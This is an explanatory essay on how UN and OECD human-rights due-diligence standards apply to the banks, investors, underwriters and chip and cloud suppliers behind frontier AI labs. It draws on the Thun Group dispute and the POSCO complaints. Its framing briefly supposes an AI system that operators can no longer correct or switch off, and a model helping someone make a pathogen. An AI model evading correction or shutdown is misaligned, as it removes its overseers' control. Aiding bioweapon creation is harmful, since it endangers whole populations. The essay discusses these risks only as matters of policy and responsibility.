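# Human-rights due diligence for the financiers and suppliers of frontier AI

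## What do the UN and OECD standards ask of financiers and suppliers?

Human-rights due diligence is the continuing process by which a company identifies, prevents, mitigates and accounts for the harm its business may do to people's rights. Two international standards describe this process. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (the UN Guiding Principles) date from 2011. The Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises on Responsible Business Conduct (the OECD Guidelines) come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, which last updated them in 2023. Neither standard is legally binding on companies, but both cover the businesses that finance, supply or buy from a company that does harm, as well as the company itself.

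Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, depend heavily on financiers and suppliers. A hypothetical lab with typical backers might have a pension fund that holds 2% of its shares and a bank that has lent it money to pay for computing. It might train its models in a cloud provider's data centres, on processors the provider bought from a chipmaker. If the lab's next model could help a small group of people make a dangerous pathogen, the lab would plainly owe something to the people the pathogen might kill. What would the pension fund, the bank, the cloud provider and the chipmaker owe them?

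Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes death or loss of human control on the scale of whole societies, up to human extinction. A malicious user could, for example, use AI to create a pathogen that kills on that scale. Catastrophe could also happen without a malicious user, if operators can no longer correct or switch off an AI system. AI researchers disagree sharply about how likely such outcomes are. Some treat extinction as a serious possibility, while others think it is so unlikely that focusing on it distracts from harms that are already happening.

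### The UN Guiding Principles

Christine Chow's *From Ruggie to Resilience*, an investment manager's history of the UN Principles, recounts that an earlier UN draft, from 2003, would have placed mandatory human-rights obligations on companies. Most states had strong reservations, and the UN abandoned the draft in 2005. That year the political scientist John Ruggie became the UN's special representative on business and human rights. In the Principles, he left legal obligations with states, where they already lay, and separately described what society expects of companies.

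The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) have three parts: the state's duty to protect human rights, the company's responsibility to respect them, and access to remedy for people whose rights a business has harmed. The Human Rights Council endorsed them on 16 June 2011. They create no new obligations in international law, and legal liability remains a matter for national courts and legislatures. But the responsibility to respect human rights applies to every company, whatever its size, sector or ownership, and it applies in addition to national law. A bank therefore has this responsibility even if it only lends money or its home country has no statute on AI. The responsibility covers, at a minimum, the rights in the International Bill of Human Rights, which include the right to life, and the core labour rights of the International Labour Organization.

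Four of the 31 Principles matter most for financiers and suppliers. Principle 13 says companies should avoid causing or contributing to adverse impacts through their own activities, and should address those that occur. (An adverse impact removes or reduces a person's ability to enjoy a human right, and that person is called a rights-holder.) Companies should also try to prevent or mitigate impacts that a business relationship links directly to their operations, products or services, even if they did not contribute to them. The United Nations defines "activities" to include omissions, and "business relationships" to include entities anywhere in a company's value chain. The lab therefore seems to count as one of our chipmaker's business relationships, even though the chipmaker sold its processors to somebody else.

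Under Principle 17, due diligence means that a company assesses its actual and potential impacts, acts on the findings, tracks how well its response works, and communicates what it has done. The company should start as early as possible, because the terms of a contract can already raise or lower the risk, and continue for as long as it operates. The bank has to consider how its loan might affect rights-holders, as well as whether the lab can repay it. Good due diligence may help a company defend itself against a legal claim, but the United Nations warns companies not to assume that it will absolve them.

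The commentary on Principle 18 adds that the purpose of the assessment is to understand "the specific impacts on specific people", where possible by consulting them. If a company cannot consult them, it should turn to independent experts and civil society. Direct consultation is more practical with a village beside a mine than with the possible victims of a pandemic.

### Cause, contribute, directly linked

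Under Principles 19 and 22, what a company should do after the assessment depends on how it is involved in an adverse impact. A company *causes* the impact when its own acts or omissions are enough to produce it. It *contributes* when its acts or omissions produce the impact together with those of others, or make another party more likely to produce it. It is *directly linked* when it has done neither, but a business relationship connects the impact to its operations, products or services.

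| Tier | Stop or prevent | Use leverage | Provide remediation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Yes: the impact itself | Does not arise, since the impact is the company's own | Yes |
| Contribute | Yes: the company's own contribution | Yes, to reduce whatever impact remains | Yes |
| Directly linked | Only through the other party | Yes, and try to build it where it is lacking | No, though the company may choose to take part |

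The OECD (2026) gives examples of the tiers in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (the OECD AI guidance). A developer causes harm to its users' privacy if it trains a model on their private data and fails to stop the model from leaking that data. In another example, a developer sells a workplace surveillance system to a firm with a reported record of illegal union-busting, and the firm uses it to decide whom to dismiss. The developer contributes to the harm because the system's intended use was likely to do harm, the system lacked sufficient safeguards, and the customer's record made harm more likely. If the developer had instead supplied the system to a university for a productivity study, and the university had then secretly monitored its own staff, the developer would not have contributed, because it had no reason to expect harm from the stated use or the customer. A company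 is directly linked to harm if, for example, it buys labelled medical images from a supplier whose workers suffer psychologically from the labelling.

Under the OECD standard, a financier or supplier contributes to a harm only if its contribution is substantial, which excludes minor or trivial ones. Facilitating or encouraging what someone else does can count. A direct link may also become a contribution over time, for example if the buyer of the medical images keeps buying and does nothing about the workers.

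None of these examples features a shareholder, a lender, a cloud provider or a chipmaker, so they apply to such companies only by analogy. If the lab's own system did the damage without anyone else's help, the lab would be the cause. If a malicious user made the pathogen with the model's help and the lab had neglected its safeguards, the lab would struggle to deny that it contributed. For the companies behind the lab, direct linkage is the natural starting point. Providers of capital, Chow writes, rarely cause harm and infrequently contribute to it, but are routinely linked to it through what they finance. Whether a loan can ever amount to a contribution is contested, and a similar question arises for the sale of chips and computing time. The answer matters because, as the last column of the table shows, a company that contributes to harm owes the victims remediation, while one that is merely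 linked to it does not.

The table uses two terms that need defining, leverage and remediation. A third term, severity, determines which impacts a company should deal with first.

*Leverage* is the ability to change the harmful practices of another party. Our bank has some if it can write conditions into the loan, but the pension fund, with its 2%, has little on its own. A company that has leverage should use it, and one that lacks it should look for ways to gain it, for instance by offering incentives or working with others. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship after weighing the harm that leaving may do, which is known as responsible disengagement. The decision also depends on how severe the abuse is and how crucial the relationship is to the company. The United Nations' example of a crucial relationship is one that supplies something essential for which the company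 has no reasonable alternative source. This fits the lab's dependence on the chipmaker much better than the chipmaker's dependence on the lab. A company that stays while the abuse continues should be able to show its efforts to reduce the harm and be ready to accept the reputational, financial or legal consequences.

*Remediation* means making good a harm. It can be an apology, restitution, rehabilitation, compensation or a guarantee that the harm will not recur. Under Principle 22, a company that has caused or contributed to a harm should provide remediation or cooperate in it. The worst AI outcomes would leave nobody to receive remediation, so the standards can help against those outcomes only through their provisions on prevention and leverage.

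The three components of *severity* are how grave an impact is (scale), how many people it reaches (scope) and how hard it is to undo (irremediability). Under Principle 24, a company that cannot address every impact at once should start with those that are most severe or that delay would make irremediable. The OECD illustrates scale with an AI system that determines the length of criminal sentences, scope with a biased welfare system that costs thousands of families their financial aid, and irremediability with a chatbot that recommends self-harm to a user. A society-wide catastrophe would be graver, reach more people and be harder to undo than any of these examples.

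### The OECD Guidelines and their complaints system

Governments first adopted the OECD Guidelines in 1976, before the UN Guiding Principles existed, and in 2011 added a chapter on human rights that follows the UN text. The two standards now share the three tiers and the same idea of due diligence, but the OECD Guidelines cover more subjects. The OECD (2023) describes them as recommendations from governments to multinational enterprises, on matters that also include the environment, bribery, consumer interests, technology, competition and taxation. Companies are free to disregard them, but according to OECD Watch's *OECD Guidelines*, an explanatory page from an international network of civil society organisations, governments that sign up must make sure the Guidelines take effect.

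Due diligence under the OECD Guidelines has six steps:

1. Build responsible business conduct into the company's policies and management systems.
2. Identify and assess actual and potential adverse impacts.
3. Cease, prevent and mitigate them.
4. Track what the company has done and what came of it.
5. Communicate how the company is addressing its impacts.
6. Provide remediation, or cooperate in it, where appropriate.

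Steps 2 to 5 of the OECD process match the four parts of Principle 17. The UN Guiding Principles also cover the policy commitment and remediation, but under separate headings, so the two standards differ mostly in how they organize the steps. The OECD intends companies to carry out the steps simultaneously and repeatedly. It also expects each company to do its own part without shifting responsibility onto others, so a financier or supplier can't claim that safety is the lab's business alone.

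The OECD Guidelines have a dedicated complaints process, which the UN Guiding Principles lack. Every government that adheres to the Guidelines must set up a National Contact Point, an office that promotes them and handles complaints that a company has breached them. There are 52 of these offices. Any interested person or organisation, from any country, may file a complaint about a company that operates in or from the office's country. If other countries are involved, the office first coordinates with its counterparts there. It then decides whether the complaint merits further examination and, if so, offers to mediate. It closes the case with a public statement, which may include recommendations or a finding that the company breached the Guidelines. It may check later whether the company has complied.

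A National Contact Point cannot fine a company or force it to take part, and it is no substitute for a court. The OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026), an annual report covering 2025, reports that the offices received 120 complaints that year, compared with a previous record of 58. They closed 56 cases, 26 of which they had declined to take up. The acceptance rate was 86% for complaints from non-governmental organisations and 39% for those from individuals.

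The same report describes a complaint against Uber that an international alliance of drivers filed with the Dutch National Contact Point in April 2021. The two sides could not agree on terms for mediation. In May 2025 the office issued recommendations after finding that Uber had fallen short in three respects. One was how it deactivated drivers' accounts, which carried risks from algorithmic decision-making. If a complaint about an AI model took this long, the model would probably be out of use before the case ended.

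Complaints under the OECD Guidelines have already named financiers. In 2019 Korean and Indonesian organisations complained to the Korean National Contact Point about the clearing of roughly 27,000 hectares of rainforest in Papua for palm oil. Chow reports that they named the plantation's controlling owner, POSCO International, a shareholder, Korea's National Pension Service, and a lender, the Export-Import Bank of Korea. The office accepted that the Guidelines applied to the bank. Within months POSCO had adopted a policy against deforestation, but the case closed in 2022 without any remedy in Papua. Chow concludes that these offices work as signalling devices. Their findings can influence investors and, in some countries, serve as evidence in court, but they rarely deliver anything to the rights-holders. For the pension fund and the bank financing our lab, the realistic threat is an embarrassing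 public finding.

### The OECD AI guidance

General standards do not specify what due diligence on an AI system involves. The OECD AI guidance, published in February 2026, is meant to help companies work this out. An expert group of more than 100 people from governments, business, trade unions and civil society did the preparatory work. *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, says that all OECD members, 17 partner governments and the European Union back the guidance, and calls it the first internationally agreed, government-backed guidance of its kind. The guidance is voluntary, like the Guidelines it interprets.

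The OECD sorts companies into three groups by what they do:

- Group 1 supplies the inputs to AI systems.
- Group 2 designs, develops, deploys and operates them.
- Group 3 uses them in its own business.

Group 1 expressly includes providers of capital, such as banks and venture capital funds, along with cloud and compute providers and semiconductor manufacturers. All four companies behind our lab belong to it. The groups overlap, so a cloud provider that also builds its own models falls into both Groups 1 and 2. The guidance's main contribution on backers' responsibilities is to make clear that due diligence on AI is their concern too. Most of its practical examples concern Group 2, but it also offers investors a list of suggested measures and suppliers some advice on using their leverage.

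The OECD chose not to say which risks matter most. It calls its approach "risk-agnostic" and leaves each company to set its own priorities in the light of its circumstances. The OECD says this is meant to keep the guidance from going out of date, which is a fair concern in a field that changes so quickly, but the choice disappointed two of the bodies it had consulted. In *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*, a statement from TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, general secretary Veronica Nilsson called the result "little more than a collection of broadly available information". Unions had hoped for concrete recommendations that they could compare with what companies do.

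OECD Watch was somewhat more favourable. It welcomed the guidance's application of the six steps to AI, the breadth of the three groups and the emphasis on engaging with the people affected. It also identified three gaps. The guidance does not set out and illustrate the wide range of harms that AI can do to human rights, workers, the environment and society. It does not address the role of governments as users of AI and, in repressive states, as potential misusers of it. It also mentions only indirectly the weaknesses of other AI laws and standards, especially on stakeholder engagement and remedy. OECD Watch still advises civil society groups to cite the guidance in complaints.

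The first of those gaps matters most for catastrophic AI risk. The guidance reproduces a list of high-risk uses from other frameworks. The first entry is uses that pose chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, including help with developing weapons, so it covers our pathogen. But loss of human control over an AI system has no entry of its own. A bank that left it out of its assessment would not go against any explicit instruction, and a critic would have to argue from the general criteria for setting priorities.

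Those criteria differ slightly between the two standards, which matters when a risk's likelihood is disputed. Under the UN's Principle 24, companies rank impacts by severity alone, while the OECD has them rank by both severity and likelihood. The OECD expects developers to monitor unlikely but very severe risks as well as likely but milder ones, and to be ready to respond to whichever they consider most significant at the time. A financier who thinks an AI catastrophe is very improbable could therefore give it low priority under the OECD's test, if the reasoning was credible, but would find that much harder to justify under the UN's.

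## Can a loan or a share offering make a bank a contributor to harm?

A bank that lends to a frontier lab is directly linked to any harm the lab does with the money. In 2017, a group of large banks publicly disagreed with the UN human rights office and John Ruggie, who had drafted the UN Guiding Principles, about whether a bank can also contribute to a harm caused by its client. The answer determines whether banks can ever owe remediation to the people their clients harm.

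### The banks' paper and Ruggie's reply

The Thun Group, an informal circle of bank representatives, began meeting in 2011 to work out what the UN Guiding Principles mean for banking. It set out its position in January 2017 in the *Discussion Paper on the Implications of UN Guiding Principles 13 & 17*. Under Principle 13, companies should avoid causing or contributing to harm "through their own activities". The banks read this phrase narrowly, as covering chiefly matters such as a bank's employment practices. They reasoned that a mine is the client's activity, so a bank that finances the mine generally neither causes nor contributes to the harm there. In their view, a bank could only be directly linked to what its clients did, and the duty to provide remedy did not apply.

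The banks distinguished between degrees of linkage, which they called *proximity*, based on the type of financial product. A loan for one mine puts the bank in high proximity to harm at that mine. A general-purpose loan to the parent company puts it in low proximity to the same harm, unless similar harm occurs throughout the company. If the money went to a different subsidiary, the bank has no link to the harm. In the banks' view, weak due diligence might lead a bank to a bad decision and damage its reputation, but it would not change the proximity or make the bank responsible for what the client did.

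In *Comments on Thun Group of Banks Discussion Paper*, Ruggie (2017) replied on 21 February that he was "deeply troubled" and that the banks' reading had no basis in the Principles. He argued that contribution and linkage form a continuum. Where a case falls on it depends on how far the company enabled, encouraged or motivated the harm, how far it knew or should have known about it, and the quality of its mitigation efforts. The banks had bypassed all three factors by ruling out contribution from the start.

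Ruggie also pointed out that the Principles never mention proximity. He thought the type of loan was a poor guide to how much a bank should investigate, and gave the example of a general corporate loan to a private prison company accused of severe abuses. In his view, the bank should investigate in depth and, if it goes ahead, impose strict conditions. If it lends without doing either, it has contributed to whatever harm follows, even though the loan is not for any particular prison. He found it ironic that the banks in the paper's hypothetical cases gathered information, put pressure on clients and sometimes walked away, as they would if they thought carelessness could make them contributors.

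### The UN human rights office's tests

BankTrack, an NGO that campaigns on bank finance, asked the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) how the Principles apply to banks. OHCHR answered in June 2017 that a bank's "own activities" cover its decisions and omissions involving third parties, including providing finance to clients. It therefore rejected the narrow reading of the phrase.

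The harm that banks cause themselves is mostly to their own staff, for example through discrimination in hiring. If the harm also depended on a client's conduct, the question is whether the bank contributed to it or was merely linked to it. OHCHR describes two ways a bank can contribute.

A bank *incentivises* harm when a specific action or decision it takes, beyond merely having the client, motivates the client to behave harmfully. For example, it might advise a client to cut costs on an infrastructure project even though the cuts make it much more likely that people nearby will lose their livelihoods.

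A bank *facilitates* harm when it adds to the conditions that allow someone else to do it. OHCHR said that providing finance is a service to commerce and is not in itself the problem. The bank is at fault when it knows, or should know, that a client or project carries a human-rights risk and does nothing to require, encourage or help the client to prevent it. If a bank finances a project that clearly threatens to displace people by force, and takes no steps to get its client to prevent this, it may have contributed to the displacement. If the bank had taken reasonable steps and the displacement still happened, it would in principle be only linked to the harm.

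The words "should know" make the quality of due diligence important. A bank that fails to investigate cannot plead ignorance of what it would have found, and good policies do not help a bank whose staff ignore them. But if an outside group later points out a problem that the bank missed, the bank has not necessarily fallen short, provided it can show that it made a reasonable effort.

Whether a bank contributes to harm therefore depends on its conduct. OHCHR reasons that a test based on outcomes would make a bank a contributor to every harm associated with its finance, however hard it had tried to prevent it. A test based on conduct is useful for catastrophic AI risk because critics and regulators can apply it before any catastrophe, while the bank can still change course.

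A bank's position can also change after it has paid out a loan. If it learns that the loan is connected to a continuing abuse, it is at first linked to that abuse. It may come to facilitate the abuse if it fails over time to take reasonable steps, such as raising the problem with the client's board or making further finance conditional on a solution. Having little influence over the client does not release the bank from responsibility, since OHCHR treats influence and involvement in the harm as separate questions. OHCHR regards proximity as, at most, a sign of how much influence the bank has.

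### How large must a contribution be?

Unlike the UN text, the OECD text requires a contribution to be substantial. OHCHR thought the difference small in practice. A contribution has to make the harm happen or make it more likely, so conduct with only a trivial effect on the client would not qualify under either standard. The difference might still matter to a bank with a small part in a large loan. The bank could argue under the OECD text that its part was too minor to count, while under the UN text the size of its part would bear more on how much remediation it owes than on whether it had contributed.

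The compensation a bank provides should match its share of responsibility for the harm, but OHCHR gave no formula for calculating it. The client has the main responsibility. If the client is already compensating the victims, or a court is dealing with their claims, the bank can usually defer to that process and cooperate with it. If the client refuses to pay, the bank should press it to pay, perhaps by withholding further funds, and should still pay its own share.

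OHCHR doubts that a bank should pay for all the harm merely because nobody else will or can, since this would encourage other contributors to deny responsibility. After a large AI disaster, the damage could far exceed the lab's assets, so most of the losses might remain uncovered even if a bank paid its own share in full. A bank that denies it contributed need not pay until a court or another binding process requires it to, though it should cooperate in good faith with any legitimate process.

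### What the banks conceded

The Thun Group decided in June 2017 to clarify its paper after questions from civil society, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Thun Group of Banks releases new Paper*. In December it published its *Paper on the Implications of UN Guiding Principles 13b & 17* (2017). The banks now accepted that finance may amount to contribution "under exceptional circumstances", and that a contributor has to provide remediation. They did not say what those circumstances were, and expressly left the question outside the paper's scope. They kept the idea of proximity but warned against confusing it with leverage.

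In the revision, the banks wrote that a bank with a sound due diligence process will in most cases be only linked to harm. This suggests that a bank without one might contribute to it, which was OHCHR's point. But the banks also repeated that insufficient due diligence does not make a bank responsible for what its client did. Their example was a bank that could not have obtained the relevant information with appropriate effort, and OHCHR would presumably excuse that bank too. A bank that could have found out and did not try is a harder case, and both versions of the paper leave out banks that do no due diligence at all.

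The OECD took up the question two years later, with an advisory group that included leading banks, governments and civil society. The OECD's *Due Diligence for Responsible Corporate Lending and Securities Underwriting* (2019) follows OHCHR in accepting that banks can incentivise or facilitate harm, but is more specific about when. It judges whether a contribution is substantial by how far the bank increased the risk, how foreseeable the harm was, and how far the bank's actions actually reduced the risk. The OECD says that a bank may have facilitated harm if all of the following are true:

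- The harm was foreseeable.
- The bank knew, or it was likely, that the money would go to the client's high-risk activities, or almost everything the client did carried a high risk of that type of harm.
- The bank provided the finance without adequate due diligence.

BankTrack's *New OECD guidance clarifies banks’ responsibilities to prevent and address adverse impacts*, an analysis written with OECD Watch, identified seven areas of important progress in the guidance.

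### How good is the banks' case?

The banks' most practical argument is that their information is limited. A large bank may have thousands of clients, many of which disclose little. The OECD's *Due diligence essentials for responsible banking and capital markets* (2026) estimates that only 5,000 to 10,000 of the world's 80,000 or so multinational companies publish reports on their environmental and social performance. A bank that asks a client for more information can lose the business. In one of the Thun Group's hypothetical cases, an electronics company accused of using forced labour drops the only bank that asks further questions, and the other banks carry on without it.

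This argument is strongest for obscure clients, and frontier labs are well known. The OECD names generative AI as a key area of concern in venture capital, and its AI guidance lists help with biological weapons as a high-risk use. A bank lending to a lab would therefore struggle to claim that it had no reason to look for risks. The bank may well be unable to judge how dangerous an unreleased model is, because the lab holds most of the evidence. But it can ask for that evidence before it lends, when it has the most influence, and refuse the loan if the lab's answers are poor.

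The second argument concerns general-purpose loans, which leave the borrower free to decide how to spend the money. If a conglomerate has forty businesses and one of them pollutes a river, a lender to the parent company may have had nothing to do with the pollution. The OECD's conditions give that lender a real defence, because it did not know where the money would go and most of the borrower's business was harmless. The defence weakens as the borrower's business becomes narrower. Ruggie's prison company is a good counterexample because almost any use of the loan would support running prisons.

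The banks also stress that the client is responsible for its own conduct. Nobody in the dispute denied this, and OHCHR wrote that a client keeps all its own responsibilities whatever its bank has done. But two parties can be responsible for the same harm, so the client's responsibility does not rule out the bank's.

### Should contribution depend on how careful a bank was?

A more philosophical objection to OHCHR's approach is that it makes a bank's contribution to harm depend partly on how careful the bank was. Suppose two banks lend a lab the same amount on the same day. The first examines the lab's safeguards and makes it promise improvements, which the lab never carries out. The second does neither. A terrorist later uses the lab's model to make a pathogen. The two loans played the same part in what happened, yet on OHCHR's tests the first bank is probably only linked to the harm, while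 the second may have contributed to it. If "contribute" describes a causal relationship, this looks like a mistake, because a bank's carefulness affects how much we should blame it but doesn't change what its money did. The Thun Group's idea of proximity avoids this problem because it depends on the type of product, which is the same however careless the bank is.

Carelessness often makes a causal difference. A bank's demands have some chance of working, so a bank that makes none removes a chance of preventing the harm. But this does not establish a causal difference in the example, where the first bank's demands achieved nothing.

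A better reply is that contribution, as these standards use the word, depends on fault as well as causation. It resembles negligence in law, which requires both a causal connection to the harm and a failure to take proper care. Courts usually treat these as two questions, while the standards combine them under a word that suggests only causation. The word is misleading, but it is coherent to reserve the duty to pay for banks that were both involved and at fault.

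The approach has drawbacks. Whether victims have a claim against a bank depends on what it did in private, and in some countries client confidentiality may prevent them from even learning that it financed the lab. Banks may also be tempted to collect paperwork that makes them look careful but protects nobody. The OECD's factors guard against this somewhat better than OHCHR's, because they include how far the bank's efforts actually reduced the risk. The first bank could not point to any reduction, although its due diligence would still count in its favour.

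### A general corporate loan to a frontier lab

The hypothetical bank from the previous section lent the lab money for computing, and the lab's next model might help someone make a pathogen. For a general loan, the OECD advises a bank to start by assessing the client as a whole. It suggests a closer look at a particular project or asset if the risks are severe, if the bank knows what the money is for, or if one asset brings in most of the client's revenue. A lab that gets most of its revenue from a single family of models could meet all these conditions, so the bank should probably examine the models as well as the company's policies.

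The harm is foreseeable in the sense that the lab's backers can readily find warnings about it. This is clearer for the pathogen than for a loss of human control, which the OECD AI guidance does not list separately. It is harder to establish how the money will be used, because computing can serve existing customers or train new models. Loan documents showing that the money was for training the next model would count towards contribution. If the lab was refinancing old debt, a critic would have to show that almost all of the lab's activities carried a high risk of this type of harm, which would be difficult because most people use a general-purpose model for harmless things. The critic could answer that every use depends on the same model, so a failure of its safeguards is a failure of the main product.

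The OECD adds in a footnote that diffuse, cross-border harms such as climate change may need "a more nuanced analysis", but it does not provide one. A pandemic caused with the help of AI could affect as many countries as climate change does, but investigators might be able to trace it to one model from one lab. Because greenhouse gases come from many sources, the path from a loan to the harm could be easier to follow for AI than for climate change.

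If the first two conditions were met, whether the bank contributed to the harm would depend on its due diligence. The OECD gives the example of a bank that lends after accepting an inadequate environmental and social assessment from its client. If harm results because the assessment missed the risk, the bank may have facilitated that harm. Our bank would be in a similar position if it accepted the lab's assurance that its model was safe without asking how the lab had tested it or whether anyone independent had checked. The bank could defend itself by showing that it had good reason to investigate other clients first. But the OECD says severity is the predominant factor in setting priorities among human-rights risks, so the bank would need a strong argument for delaying its investigation of a pandemic risk.

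The bank could also contribute by incentivising harm. The OECD found it hard to identify real examples of this in general lending, but one is easy to imagine for a lab. The bank might offer the lab a lower interest rate for releasing its model by a certain date, knowing that the lab could meet the date only by cutting its safety tests short. That would be a specific decision that encouraged the harm, and harder to excuse than an omission.

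A bank that is at first only linked to harm could later become a contributor. If the lab's safeguards failed badly and the bank lent it more money without asking it to fix them, the bank would be moving from linkage toward contribution. The position is less clear if the bank only gave the lab longer to repay. In one of the Thun Group of Banks' cases, a borrower acquires a business accused of severe abuses, and its bank then extends the term of an existing loan without lending more. The Thun Group concluded that the bank was not linked to the abuses because it had provided no new money. By similar reasoning, the lab's bank might claim to have no link to any model the lab built after the original loan. Ruggie rejected the general premise that linkage exists only when money flows, because the bank still has a contract with its client.

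### The underwriting of Anthropic's share offering

An underwriter raises capital for a company by selling its shares or bonds to investors. One or more lead managers normally run the sale, and other banks take smaller roles. On 20 November 2026, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, announced that it had completed its initial public offering of 1,127,000,000 shares at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion. The Next Web had reported in June that Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs would lead the offering and that JPMorgan was also working on it. The two lead banks each earned $113 million in fees, according to Chittum (2026). JPMorgan took part in the Thun Group's work in 2017, but the other two banks were not on Ruggie's list of participants.

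The OECD applies the same conditions to underwriting as to lending. The harm was about as foreseeable as with our hypothetical loan. Whether the underwriting met the second condition would depend on what Anthropic told the banks and investors about how it planned to use the money. If a large part was for training more capable models, it probably would.

The remaining condition is adequate due diligence, and the ordinary checks before a share offering do not satisfy it. Banks make those checks to find financial, legal and reputational risks to themselves and their clients. A prospectus, the document that describes the offering to investors, can warn that criminals might misuse a company's models. Such a warning helps investors value the shares, but it does not reduce the chance that someone will use the models to make a pathogen. The OECD wants banks to encourage such disclosure, and also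 to identify risks and agree on possible remedies before the sale begins.

The Thun Group's closest case is the Hong Kong listing of a mining company's African assets, where working conditions were poor. The underwriter sends an independent consultant to the site and requires the company to improve its labour practices and set up a grievance mechanism. It also has the company include these commitments in the prospectus, so that the company remains accountable to its investors for them after the bank has left. For an AI company, the equivalent might be an independent test of its safeguards, followed by public commitments to fix any weaknesses it finds.

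In the same case, the banks say that the underwriter's link to the harm ends when the shares are sold. This is hard to accept, because the company keeps the money and may spend it on a dangerous model years later. The bank does lose most of its influence after the sale, but OHCHR treats influence and involvement as separate questions. An underwriter therefore has to do nearly all of its due diligence before the sale.

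The underwriters of the Anthropic offering would look more like contributors if they had known of a serious, uncorrected weakness in the company's safeguards and gone ahead without asking for a fix, or if they had advised the company to cut safety spending or to release a model early to raise the share price. They would look merely linked if they had questioned the company closely about catastrophic misuse and obtained credible commitments. The number of shares and the size of the fees don't help to decide between the two.

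It may also be difficult to establish what a bank knew. Regulators require banks to keep sensitive information from passing between departments before a public offering, so a bank's lending team might know about a problem that its underwriters are unaware of. The OECD recognises that these barriers can hinder due diligence, but does not say whether they excuse a bank that missed a problem because of them.

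Finally, the underwriters could argue that the offering may not have substantially increased any risk, because Anthropic had raised $65 billion from private investors in May and would have found the money without them. But every backer of a sought-after company could say the same, and then none of them would have contributed to harm. The OECD treats competition between banks as a limit on their leverage, not as a factor in deciding whether they contributed. A bank with a minor role in the offering has a better argument, since it would have had less time and less access to the company than the lead managers, and so less opportunity to discover a problem.

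## What is an investor with a small stake responsible for?

The pension fund that owns 2% of the hypothetical lab has little influence over it on its own. Some investors have argued that a holding this small gives them no responsibility under the UN and OECD standards. UN and OECD bodies have rejected that argument, but they have found index funds and shares held for clients harder to address.

### Why a small shareholding counts

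OHCHR addressed the question in two letters in 2013. The first, dated 26 April, went to SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies. According to the *Final Statement* (2013) of the Norwegian National Contact Point (NCP) on a complaint described below, OHCHR wrote that nothing in the UN Guiding Principles limits them to majority shareholdings. The Principles define business relationships broadly, with no minimum size, so these include minority shareholdings.

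The second letter, dated 27 November, went to the chair of the OECD's working party on responsible business conduct and concerned the phrase "directly linked". Many financial institutions had said they were only indirectly linked to harm done by the companies they financed, which seemed to put that harm outside the standards. BankTrack's *OECD releases letters clarifying banks’ human rights responsibilities* quotes OHCHR's answer that there is either a direct link or no link, and that a direct link can arise through a company the institution has invested in.

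The negotiators of the 2011 OECD Guidelines still meant the word "directly" to exclude extremely loose associations, according to a note by Roel Nieuwenkamp, who had chaired the negotiations (OECD, 2014). A shoe brand is linked to abuses in the factories that make its shoes, however far down the supply chain they are, but not to abuses in a separate factory where the same supplier makes T-shirts for another company. Nieuwenkamp admitted that the negotiators had run out of time to discuss what "directly linked" meant for finance.

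*Due diligence in the financial sector*, by the OECD officials Gillard, Bijelic and van Lindert (2014), gives an equivalent example from finance. A bank helps to finance a highway, and the highway's developer pollutes the local water while building a dam elsewhere. The bank is not linked to the pollution, although the news should make it examine the highway more closely. A shareholder in the developer is linked to the pollution, because a share is a stake in the whole company, including its work on the dam. Shareholders may therefore have more links to harm than lenders do, even when they have much less influence.

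### The POSCO complaints

In October 2012 four organisations from India, South Korea, the Netherlands and Norway complained about a steel plant that the South Korean company POSCO planned to build in the Indian state of Odisha. They said the project would physically or economically displace more than 20,000 people and that POSCO had not done proper due diligence. (The Papua complaint described earlier concerned the same corporate group but came seven years later.) The four organisations also named two POSCO shareholders. One was Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), the arm of Norway's central bank that runs the country's oil fund, which owned 0.9% of POSCO according to the Norwegian NCP. The other was the Dutch pension fund ABP, together with its asset manager, APG. The complainants wanted both investors to press POSCO harder and publish their minimum conditions for staying invested.

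The three countries' NCPs divided the work, and the Korean NCP took the complaint against POSCO itself. ABP and APG accepted the Dutch NCP's offer to mediate, contacted POSCO and the complainants, and reached an agreement with the NGOs. The Dutch NCP then confirmed that the OECD Guidelines apply to minority shareholdings, according to OECD Watch.

NBIM took the opposite course. In its own account, *Complaint regarding POSCO*, it argued that the Guidelines applied to the companies it invested in but not to itself as a minority shareholder. It said that it had no business relationship with POSCO and that a minority shareholder could not be directly linked to harm done by the company. It also thought the Norwegian NCP should have waited for the Korean office to finish. The two sides disagree about how much NBIM cooperated. NBIM says it answered questions and presented its work at a meeting,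 while the Norwegian NCP says NBIM answered none of its 32 written questions.

In May 2013 the Norwegian NCP concluded that NBIM had breached the Guidelines, mainly by refusing to cooperate and by having no strategy for responding to human-rights risks in its portfolio other than child labour. The NCP did not investigate whether the allegations about Odisha were true, because it could assess NBIM without knowing this. An investor can therefore breach the Guidelines before anyone has established that a company it invests in did harm.

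The NCP expected NBIM to work out which countries, sectors and companies carried the most serious risks and to concentrate on those, rather than study each of the roughly 7,000 companies it owned shares in. It also rejected the idea that a 0.9% stake brings 0.9% of the influence. It said that small shareholders may need more creativity to gain leverage, but can build it over time and with others. IHRB's *How the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises Relate to Investors* (2013) quotes this last point with approval.

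The case left open how hard NCPs would press investors. The Norwegian NCP (2015) declined to proceed with two further complaints against NBIM, though it upheld its recommendations. Norges Bank later excluded POSCO from the fund (ESCR-Net, *Norges Bank excludes POSCO and other companies from their pension fund*), but the stated reason was the risk of severe environmental damage, so the exclusion is weak evidence that the complaint worked.

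### Involvement is not the same as influence

NBIM's position is easier to understand if "responsible" means "able to stop the harm". But for investors, as for banks, involvement in a harm is separate from influence over it, and the size of a stake affects only influence. Nieuwenkamp's note adds that a company's leverage affects the kind and amount of due diligence it should do, but not whether it should do any.

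The OECD's *Responsible business conduct for institutional investors* (2017) builds on this distinction. It says that when a company in an investor's portfolio does harm or risks doing so, the investor is directly linked to that harm or risk in the vast majority of cases. The investor should look for such risks before and after it invests, starting with the most severe. It should then try to influence the company and report on its own actions.

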